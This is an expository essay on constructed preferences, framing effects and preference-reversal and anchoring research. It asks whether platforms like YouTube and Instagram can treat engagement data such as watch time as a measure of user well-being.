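# Constructed Preferences, Framing Effects and the Use of User Behaviour as a Measure of Well-being

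## How user behaviour came to stand for well-being

Constructed preferences are preferences that people form while making a choice or answering a question, rather than retrieve from memory. Framing effects are changes in choice caused by how the options are presented, when the options themselves stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied both for more than half a century, mostly with gambles, prices and medical decisions. Their findings now bear on online services, which record what users click, watch and rate, and often treat that record as evidence of what improves users' well-being, or welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them.

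Suppose a video service tests two versions of its feed, each on half of its users. After a month, people with the second version are watching for longer, so the team keeps it and reports that users are better off. YouTube reasoned in much the same way in 2012, when it switched from favouring the videos that drew the most clicks to favouring those that kept people watching. In a post for video makers titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reported that viewing time across the site had risen immediately, and that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier" with what they have found.

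The same change also cut views by 20%, according to Cristos Goodrow's later account of the recommendation system, written for YouTube. The new version was therefore worse when measured by clicks but better when measured by minutes watched. YouTube had a sensible reason to trust the minutes. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match clicks on one video after another of people in their bedrooms talking about it, and every click counts as a success. But that reason came from thinking about what the fan wanted, and could not have come from the behaviour alone.

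### From a record of use to a claim about welfare

Records of clicks, watch time, session length, likes and return visits are usually called engagement. Using engagement to measure well-being assumes that the recorded behaviour shows what the user chose, that the choice shows what the user preferred, and that getting what one prefers makes one better off. Each assumption can fail while the others hold. A video may keep playing in an empty room, a viewer may pick the least bad item on the screen, and someone may get what she preferred and be worse off.

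In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, put all three steps into one question before a Los Angeles jury hearing a claim that Instagram's design had harmed a young user. If people felt they were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" (WSKG, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). The reasoning is respectable. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) lists a similar idea among the standard reasons for expecting real people to choose as the theory of rational choice prescribes. People are generally good at pursuing their goals, the argument goes, especially when they have incentives and chances to learn from experience. The paper goes on to argue that the expectation fails. A diner who eats badly at a restaurant does not go back, but it is much less clear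 how well that lesson carries over to a free feed, where any harm may build up over months.

Researchers who build these systems often make the same inference. In their field, *accuracy* usually means success in predicting clicks and similar behaviour, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant evaluation method treats behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction. In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the field justifies its products as serving users' preferences, yet has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted.

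### Revealed preference

In economics, a revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses. The inference works only if the choices are consistent. Paul Samuelson stated the condition they must meet, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. According to the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*, the axiom requires that a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y from another set that contains x.

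Suppose Ana is offered two videos, a lecture and the highlights of a match, and picks the highlights. If a clip of a cat is then added to the options, she can pick the highlights or the cat without contradicting her first choice. If she picks the lecture, no fixed strict ranking of the three videos can account for both choices, because the first requires the highlights to rank above the lecture and the second requires the reverse.

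The condition also rules out circular choices. Suppose that, when offered two options at a time, Ana picks the lecture over the highlights, the highlights over the cat, and the cat over the lecture. If she is then offered all three, she must break the condition, because whichever she picks, she has already rejected it in favour of one of the other two. When a person's choices from every possible set satisfy the condition, economists can prove that a complete ranking exists and that she always picks the highest-ranked option available. They can then write the ranking as a utility function, u, which gives each option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) whenever she prefers A to B.

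That proof does not use the concept of benefit. A person who reliably chose whatever was worst for her would pass the test as easily as anyone else. The theory provides a ranking that fits her choices, but connecting that ranking with her welfare requires a further argument.

### Why a single ranking needs invariance

Samuelson's condition also relies on an observer being able to tell when two options are the same. Imagine a service that rents a film to members for £4 and to everyone else for £5. On its sign-up page, the service can call the difference a discount for members or a surcharge for non-members. The prices, the film and the membership are the same under either wording. A frame is a feature of presentation, such as this wording, that does not change the options. Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same preference.

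If a customer joins under one wording and declines under the other, a single utility function would have to give joining both a higher and a lower number than declining. An analyst could escape the contradiction by counting "joining, with a discount" and "joining, to avoid a surcharge" as different options, but would then lose any ranking of membership itself, which is needed to judge whether the customer is better off as a member. Tversky and Kahneman observe that invariance, the requirement that wording not change a preference, is so basic that theorists mostly build it into their description of the options without stating it. Some theorists had responded to awkward findings by giving up other assumptions, even transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but Tversky and Kahneman argue that a theory of rational choice cannot do without invariance.

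Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. Researchers can offer people a choice or ask them for prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up. In his review *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic, one of the psychologists who began this research, describes how both questions are asked about gambles. People state the most they would pay for a chance to play, or the least for which they would sell their ticket.

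If a person's prices and choices draw on the same preference, they should agree. Let C(A) be the smallest sum she would accept for A. She is then indifferent between A and C(A) in cash, and likewise between B and C(B). If she would choose A over B, she must also prefer C(A) to C(B), and since more money is better than less, C(A) must be the larger sum. A preference reversal, in which a person chooses one option but puts the higher price on the other, contradicts this result. Slovic concludes that nobody can represent a person's preferences as the maximisation of utility unless those preferences are stable across both descriptions and procedures.

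A platform's procedures for measuring user responses include watch time, the like button and the star rating. These can rank the same items differently without violating invariance, since a rating may measure admiration while watch time measures absorption. But if the platform treats them all as measures of a single quantity, the user's preference, then different rankings do violate invariance.

### What behaviour can show under each theory of welfare

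Even if people's rankings were perfectly stable, it would still be unclear whether getting what they rank highest makes them better off. To answer this, philosophers mostly draw on one or more of three theories, which *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) sets out for software designers.

On the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This theory offers the strongest case for using behaviour to measure well-being, because whatever reveals a person's preference also reveals what would benefit her. But its defenders usually concede that satisfying a misguided desire does a person little good. They therefore need a narrower class of welfare-relevant preferences, whose satisfaction makes the person better off or is at least good evidence that she is. A log of clicks does not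 separate these preferences from misguided ones.

Hedonism is the view that a good life is a pleasurable one. On this view, what people watch is indirect evidence of their well-being, to the extent that they seek out what they enjoy and correctly predict what they will enjoy. The time logged is the same for an hour of delight as for an hour of listless scrolling.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Under such a theory, the length of a session is little evidence of well-being unless we also know what the user did. An hour of linear algebra and an hour of quarrelling with strangers are equal in watch time, so behavioural data is useful mainly for showing which of the two the user did.

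### How recommender systems use behaviour

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting that user's behaviour. According to Goodrow, YouTube hardly personalised its recommendations in 2008. It ranked videos by popularity and showed the most popular ones on a single "Trending" page, which few people watched. The later system compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. If people who like the same tennis videos as you also enjoy jazz, it may offer you jazz, even if you have never watched any on the site. Your response becomes data for the next prediction. Goodrow says the system learns from more than 80 billion pieces of information a day, mainly clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes.

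YouTube has no fixed formula for combining these signals. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the weights differ between people, and for the same person over time. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. YouTube may therefore infer different things from the same act on different devices.

Platforms do ask people directly, to some extent. YouTube invites viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer on any given video, so the ratings in the system are mostly estimates from a model trained to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube checks these predictions against real answers that it held back from training. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes letting users steer their feeds with requests in ordinary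 language, likewise reports that recommender systems across the industry run mainly on engagement and that other signals are too sparse to have much effect.

Engagement data takes almost no effort to collect, because users produce it whenever they use a product. It is also hard to fake, since watching a documentary takes far longer than claiming to like documentaries. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Stafford traces the prestige of revealed preference in economics to its ability to expose gaps between what people say and what they do: people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger every time. He thinks this view is partly right. Video makers did try to manipulate watch time, some by shortening their videos to raise the share that viewers finished and others by padding them. YouTube warned them that neither would reliably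 work, because its system was based on the length of the whole viewing session.

Revenue was another reason to favour longer viewing. YouTube's post to video makers mentioned happier viewers, and also that longer viewing created more opportunities for revenue. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had rebuilt its service and business model around watch time, and that such metrics guided staff pay and the design of its recommendations.

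### An early attempt to find a better measure

Lyngs and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, present the difficulty as a comic dialogue. The executives of Gamaface, an invented company whose products guide three billion people through every waking and sleeping minute, meet to choose the number that the company will maximise. Randy, a libertarian, would keep engagement and correct for addiction by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. Harald, who studies users, objects that people often regret what they wanted at the time, and would minimise the regret they report afterwards. Nichola, the ethicist, distrusts regret as well, because a person who took another path might have regretted that one more, and a person without regrets may not know what she missed. She proposes using the experience of older, similar users, or a philosophy or religion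 that each user picks as a guide. Randy thinks it disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an inferred ideal self.

Lyngs and colleagues leave the argument unresolved. They conclude that every metric contains assumptions about human nature and the good life, and that few decisive arguments favour any one metric. But they don't consider all metrics equally good, and they place equating true preference with clicks or time spent clearly among the worse options. They suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences. That choice would raise the same difficulty, because, as they note in their introduction, what users say they want depends partly on how and when they are asked.

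### Three complaints about engagement

Critics of engagement make at least three separate complaints, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

One complaint is that the company wants something different from what its users want. The Los Angeles trial was largely about this. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*, describe an internal document from 2022 that projected a rise in average daily use of Instagram from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, and a message in which the head of Instagram hoped to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that such milestones were expectations, not goals, that time spent was a proxy for success against competitors, and that the company once had targets for time spent but now aimed for "utility and value". If the complaint is right, the remedy is to change incentives, law or ownership.

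Another complaint is that behaviour can reflect failures of self-control. Goodrow admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Lyngs and colleagues describe a smoker who is trying and failing to quit. Some AI methods infer a person's goals from behaviour by assuming that people choose optimally apart from random slips, and these methods may identify smoking as the smoker's true preference. In both examples, the person acts against their own considered view of what would be better. A good enough measure could in principle recover that view.

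Research on constructed preferences and framing raises the remaining complaint, that the user may have no settled preference for behaviour to reveal. Suppose that a charity runs the video service and that Ana never acts against her own judgment. She opens the feed with half an hour free and nothing in mind. She watches the lecture if it is at the top and the highlights if they are, and afterwards she would defend either choice. If the two are equally good for her, the order matters little. But the same pattern can arise when she chooses a news source or a paid subscription, where the options have different and lasting consequences. The service's test of two feeds would then record a different preference for each layout. A larger sample would measure both preferences more precisely but give no reason to satisfy one over the other.

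## Preferences formed at the moment of choice

Ana watches whichever video the service puts first. She may have had no preference until she looked at the screen, she may have had one and clicked carelessly, or she may still be finding out what she likes. A service that learns from her clicks should respond differently in each case. Psychologists have been trying to tell such cases apart since the late 1960s, at first with simple gambles.

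Slovic opens his review with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, preferences exist in the way that body temperature does, and people perceive them with some error. The second calls pitches as they are. On this view, people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people form their preferences when they choose.

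The last umpire's position is the constructed-preference thesis, which Slovic thinks best fits the evidence. He applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people form their preferences for these options while choosing, rather than reading them off a master list. They look for the dimension that seems to matter most, start from a convenient number and adjust it, or ignore small differences until one option looks clearly better. The thesis allows that some preferences are already settled, such as a lifelong dislike of coriander.

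### Noise, gaps and discovery

The most conservative alternative is that people have a stable ranking and report it with random error. A person's answers would then vary from day to day but scatter around the same ranking, and enough answers would reveal it. Anyone who averages many clicks to find out what a user likes assumes something like this.

Another possibility is that the ranking has gaps. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Suppose she cannot decide between two jobs. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year from one employer would make her prefer that job. If she is still undecided with the extra money, she has no ranking of the two jobs to report. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, thought this condition common and reasonable, because people have many goals that they cannot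 measure on one scale. Incompleteness explains why wording or layout might tip a decision, but predicting which way it will go requires an account of how people construct an answer.

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in the 1990s. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task choose impulsively and inconsistently at first. As they repeat it with real incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect preferences they had all along. Plott could therefore accept most of the psychologists' early findings and still expect the inconsistencies to fade with practice.

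### An experiment in a casino

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the sums they could win or lose. This suggested that pairs of bets could be designed to produce preference reversals. They tested this on students and then, in a study published in 1973, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One of their pairs, in chips worth 25 cents each, was as follows.

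| Bet | If the player wins | If the player loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. For the safer bet, 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9, and for the long shot, 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9. A player interested only in average winnings would have no reason to prefer either.

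Each player chose between the bets and later named the lowest price she would accept for each. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Random error does not explain these figures well. If half the players chose each bet, then about 89% of those who chose the long shot must have priced it higher, almost the same share as among those who rejected it. A player's choice was therefore nearly useless for predicting her prices. To see how much noise this would take, suppose that a share p of players truly prefer the safer bet, and that every player has the same probability r of choosing the wrong bet by mistake. The share who choose the safer bet is then

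p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r,

which equals one half only if p or r is one half. If p were one half, and mistakes in pricing also fell equally on everyone, the prices would have split evenly too, and they did not. So r has to be one half, which means that the players might as well have tossed a coin. One can still believe that these players had a stable ranking, but only by discarding their choices, and choices are what the theory of revealed preference is built on.

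More elaborate versions of the noise explanation do better. Collins and James (2015) argue that random choice, combined with the effects of the response scale, can account for reversals. This is a serious alternative to Slovic's interpretation, though it also implies that the method of asking pushes answers in a particular direction.

A player who sticks to both her choices and her prices can also lose money without playing a bet. Suppose she values the long shot at 14 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet when offered a choice. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 14 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She again holds neither bet, but has 6 fewer chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted in this pattern.

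### Economists try to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, whose presence might make people behave oddly. According to Slovic, they paid people based on their decisions, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals still occurred, which surprised them.

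Other researchers tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues raised the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average. Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. Reversals were somewhat less frequent in Reilly's experiment than in Grether and Plott's, but a substantial number persisted in both.

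By then, researchers were asking what caused preference reversals. Some theorists had suggested that people's preferences are intransitive, so that someone can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The alternative was that prices and choices measure different things, which would violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of eliciting preferences produce the same ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found a way to distinguish between these explanations in *The causes of preference reversal*.

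A player might choose the safer bet over the long shot but price the long shot at 14 chips and the safer bet at 8. The researchers also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, and looked at cases in which that sum fell between the two prices, such as 11 chips. If the player takes the long shot over 11 chips, and 11 chips over the safer bet, these choices agree with her prices, but they are circular when combined with her choice of the safer bet over the long shot. If she instead takes 11 chips over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she asked 14 chips for something she would give up for 11. If she takes the safer bet over 11 chips, she has underpriced the safer bet.

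Reversals occurred at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only 10% of them were circular, and the rest broke procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest cause, accounting for nearly two thirds of the total. This was evidence against regret theory and other accounts that explained reversals by giving up transitivity. The result may not hold everywhere, since economists who later studied choices between delayed payments found similar rates of reversal but much more circularity. Slovic also points out that "overpriced" means only that the price is higher than the person's own choices imply, and the choices could equally be at fault.

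### Why choices and prices disagree

The leading explanation of the overpricing is scale compatibility, the tendency for a feature of an option to weigh more in a person's answer when it is on the same scale as the answer. Because prices and prizes are both sums of money, someone pricing the long shot is likely to start from the 79 chips she could win and adjust downwards for the small chance of winning and the possible loss. Someone pricing the safer bet starts from 12. People tend to adjust too little, which inflates the price much more when the starting point is 79.

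If compatibility causes reversals, they should become less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky offered some bets with cash prizes and others with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to every cinema in town. The rate of reversals was 41% for the cash bets and 24% for the others. Compatibility therefore seems to explain much of the effect, though a rate of 24% is still substantial.

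The same idea predicts reversals where no risk is involved. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing between them, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put the higher price on the later one. David Schkade and Eric Johnson found some direct evidence about attention by recording how long people looked at the payoffs and the probabilities on a computer screen. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference.

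The act of choosing tends to make people give extra weight to whichever attribute they think most important, which psychologists call the prominence effect. In one experiment, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. The researchers used these answers to infer which programme each person would prefer. For example, the programme that saved more lives cost $55 million, so someone who thought the two would be equally attractive if it cost $40 million should prefer the cheaper one. Only 4% of the inferred preferences favoured the programme that saved more lives.

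Tversky and his co-authors suggested that people approach the two tasks differently. A person who has to choose looks for a reason, and saving more lives is an excellent one and easy to defend to others. A person who has to fill in a number must decide how many dollars a life is worth, and calculating this leads her to give the cost more weight. Another group of researchers found the same split with cleaner air and a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference in this way.

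Slovic groups rating scales with pricing and other forms of matching, so the prominence effect is another reason a platform's clicks and star ratings may rank the same items differently.

Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan set out in 2007, explains how people construct preferences through memory. To decide what a mug is worth to her, a person asks herself a series of questions, such as what is good about having the mug and what is good about having the money. Answers to the first question come easily, and they make it harder to recall answers to the next. People who already own the mug tend to begin with its merits, while people who are choosing between the mug and cash tend to begin with reasons to take the cash, so owners ask for more money. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the difference largely disappeared. This is some of the best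 evidence for the constructive view, because changing a step in the proposed process changed how much people valued the same mug.

### Valuations that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether something irrelevant to a decision can influence it. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real.

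Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the top group's average was between 2.2 and 3.5 times the bottom group's. Psychologists call a number that pulls later answers towards itself an anchor. Yet the students ranked related products consistently. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

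Ariely and his co-authors called this combination of an arbitrary starting point and orderly later answers "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices in mind rather than an exact figure. Suppose a student would find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. If asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could say yes or no. If she says yes, that answer sets a precedent, so she will value the better wine at more than $25 and keep her later prices consistent with it.

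Most of the other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which had no market price and which people could sample before valuing it. In one of them, 90 students set the lowest payment they would accept to listen to the noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half took the durations in increasing order and half in decreasing order. Students who began with 100 seconds asked for $3.78 on average, and those who began with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, a modest difference for six times as much noise. Each group then adjusted sensibly from its first price, and by the end the first group wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds while the second wanted only $2.01 for 100. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer, but the amount they wanted for a given duration depended heavily on which duration they had valued first.

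In an experiment with three different noises and three different anchors, the first anchor influenced the final price more than the most recent one did. This supports the idea that the first anchor acts as a precedent, because people who treated the anchors as information should have given weight to all of them. In a version without money, students chose between listening to noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, went further and reported cases in which people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

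These results suggest that orderly behaviour, such as buying less when the price goes up, does not prove that customers know what a product is worth to them. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from whatever they could afford would also buy less of a good when its price rose. Ariely and his co-authors add that a person who remembers her past choices and tries to be consistent with them may satisfy every test of revealed preference, even if her first choice was an accident.

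Their experiments also showed limits to the arbitrariness. The anchors changed the price students put on the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it among nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They also did not significantly affect whether students would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vise. Students seem to have known roughly how much they disliked the noise compared with other things, but to have had trouble turning that dislike into dollars.

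### Attempts to repeat the anchoring results

Later experiments found much weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used similar products, students in Los Angeles and computer-generated random numbers. When students named selling prices, those with the highest numbers asked for 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as those with the lowest for five of the six products, and about three times as much for the sixth, a financial calculator. In a second experiment, with buying prices, the calculator's ratio was only 0.7, so the earlier figure was probably due to chance. A third experiment, which left out the explanation of why honest answers were in the students' interest, also found weak effects. A fourth used lotteries and found no anchoring.

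Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small, and suggest that it disappears when people know the kind of object they are valuing, as they do with simple lotteries. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the casino experiment, because preference reversals are best known from simple lotteries. People who understand a gamble may ignore a random number when valuing it, yet still rank gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them.

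In 2020, economists in Amsterdam published a larger test, using an anchor that plainly carried no information. Each of 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then named their lowest selling price. Participants in the top fifth of rolls asked for 1.07 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio between the top and bottom quarters was 1.04. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the sample was large enough to make detecting a moderate effect almost certain.

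The same economists then compared 19 earlier results from experiments with real payments. Where participants could see that the anchor was random, it had no effect on their valuations, though only a few experiments were of this type. Where the anchor was informative, or might have looked informative, the effect was substantial. Social security numbers are among the anchors that might have looked informative. They have nothing to do with the price of wine, but in one earlier experiment about a third of participants thought theirs was informative.

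*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the valuation, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original product experiment. At 0.27, the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in valuations. The correlation was 0.21 for random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product. Much of the apparent conflict between the result for random anchors and the Amsterdam finding may come from how the two teams classified the experiments, because Li and colleagues count social security digits as random.

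A larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results from judgments of every kind, including estimates of facts. On average, high and low anchors moved answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, even after extensive allowance for unpublished null results. Here too the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. The effect was also weaker when people had incentives to answer well, whereas Li and colleagues found that incentives made no clear difference to valuations.

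The most striking claim of 2003, that an obviously meaningless number can triple what people will pay for ordinary goods, has not held up well. People do respond to numbers that seem informative, such as a suggested donation or a "usual price" on a shop's website, and it may be quite reasonable to take such a number as a hint about quality. But the seller who picked the number has still affected how much the buyer will pay, so the payment is weaker evidence of what the product was worth to the buyer beforehand.

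### Reasons for a choice one did not make

If people construct a preference as they choose, they might still be able to report afterwards how they did it. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden tested this by secretly swapping the outcomes of people's choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

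Participants noticed the swapped photograph at the time in about 13% of cases, or about a quarter counting those where they said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons applied only to the photograph in their hand, such as earrings that the woman they had actually picked was not wearing. The researchers compared these explanations with those given for real choices and found them much the same in detail, emotion and confidence. They called the effect choice blindness, and other researchers have since looked for it in people who rate the answers of AI systems.

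The experiment is good evidence that a fluent, confident reason may have played no part in the choice it is supposed to explain, which is a warning to anyone who plans to replace clicks with interviews. The experiment does not show that the participants had no preference between the faces. They had looked at each pair for a few seconds, little depended on the answer, and they had no reason to expect a trick. A person with a stable taste in faces could still forget which of two strangers she had just pointed at. Showing that the swap changed a preference would require asking people to choose again. The same researchers later did this and found that participants had become more likely to pick the face they had wrongly been told was their choice.

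### What makes preferences firmer

Most researchers think people construct some of their preferences but not all. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes the usual view, which is that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of product and have more stable ones as they gain experience. It is harder to establish what kind of experience makes preferences stable, and whether it uncovers a preference or creates one.

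Trading alone is not enough to eliminate preference reversals. Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let people trade bets in an experimental market and still observed reversals. Joyce Berg and colleagues exploited inconsistent participants by trading bets with them until they lost money, and reversals still occurred. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated the effect: Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and Cox and Grether (1996) in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Both used markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

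Plott's hypothesis predicts this result, which is the best evidence for it. But people who lose money whenever their prices disagree with their choices have a good reason to make the two agree, whether or not they have learned anything about what they want. They could change the prices, the choices or both. Consistency at the end of such an experiment could therefore mean that people discovered their preferences or that they constructed them.

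A better test is whether people given different anchors come to agree on a price. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid for listening to the noise. Before bidding, some groups considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge. On average, the low-anchor groups wanted 67 cents for a minute of noise and the high-anchor groups wanted $2.11. This evidence is limited, because the experiment had only 53 students and a later attempt to repeat the version without an auction found weaker anchoring that was not statistically significant.

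The Amsterdam economists also had their participants trade wine in a market, then asked for their selling prices again. The average gap between a participant's price and their trading group's mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Participants may have been following the crowd, or sensibly using other people's bids to guess the wine's shop price. Either way, other traders helped shape valuations that looked more settled after the market than before.

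Deliberate effort is another way to make a preference firmer. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that if people are going to construct an answer anyway, those who ask the questions should help them do it well. They were discussing surveys that ask the public what a wetland or cleaner water is worth, and they wanted survey designers to break the decision into parts and help people weigh each one. They compared this role to that of an architect putting up a sound building, whereas earlier designers had thought of themselves as archaeologists uncovering one. A preference reached this way is just as constructed as one expressed in a hasty click, but the person can explain it and is more likely to stand by it later.

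A video feed provides some of the conditions that make preferences firmer, but not others. Its users repeat the same kind of choice thousands of times and find out within seconds whether a clip amuses them. They find out much more slowly, if at all, how a year of these choices has affected their sleep or knowledge, and they lose no money by being inconsistent. Their habits may therefore become very regular without reflecting any preference they had before using the feed. If two groups of similar users had different layouts for months and their choices still grew more alike, that would be good evidence of a preference that the layouts had not created.

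## Framing effects and how far they reach

While the casino players both chose between bets and priced them, everyone in a framing experiment answers the same question about the same options, and only the description differs. A change in choice counts as a framing effect only if the descriptions are equivalent, so that anyone who believes one must also believe the other, and the groups reading them are otherwise alike. Researchers usually make the groups alike by assigning descriptions at random.

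Much of what people call framing doesn't involve equivalent descriptions. A politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a cost to the government. These descriptions emphasize different facts, so a voter can like one and dislike the other without contradicting herself. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls this emphasis framing. He cites a count of papers from 1997 to 2007 in which about 60% studied emphasis framing and about 20% studied equivalent descriptions.

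Psychologists commonly divide experiments that compare equivalent descriptions into three kinds. In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the researcher describes the outcomes as either gains or losses. Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively, for example by calling minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it, for example by telling people that using sunscreen keeps skin healthy or that going without it risks skin damage. Goal frames are only loosely equivalent, because "if you do this, you will be safe" does not strictly imply "if you don't, you will be in danger".

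### The disease problem

The standard example of risky-choice framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read descriptions of the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

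| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (chosen by 72%) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving no one (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (chosen by 22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

The programmes are the same under both wordings. If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means that 400 die. Saving all 600 means that nobody dies, saving no one means that 600 die, and the probability of each outcome is the same under both wordings.

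The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600 = 200). This makes the choice between the programmes close, but it is not why the two wordings are equivalent. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the sure programme, and a bolder person the gamble. Description invariance rules out preferring the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper describes a similar result with statistics about lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, but only 22 are alive after five years. When people read these figures, 18% preferred radiation. When they read the same figures as deaths, with 10 patients dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, 44% did. The wording affected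 experienced physicians no less than patients.

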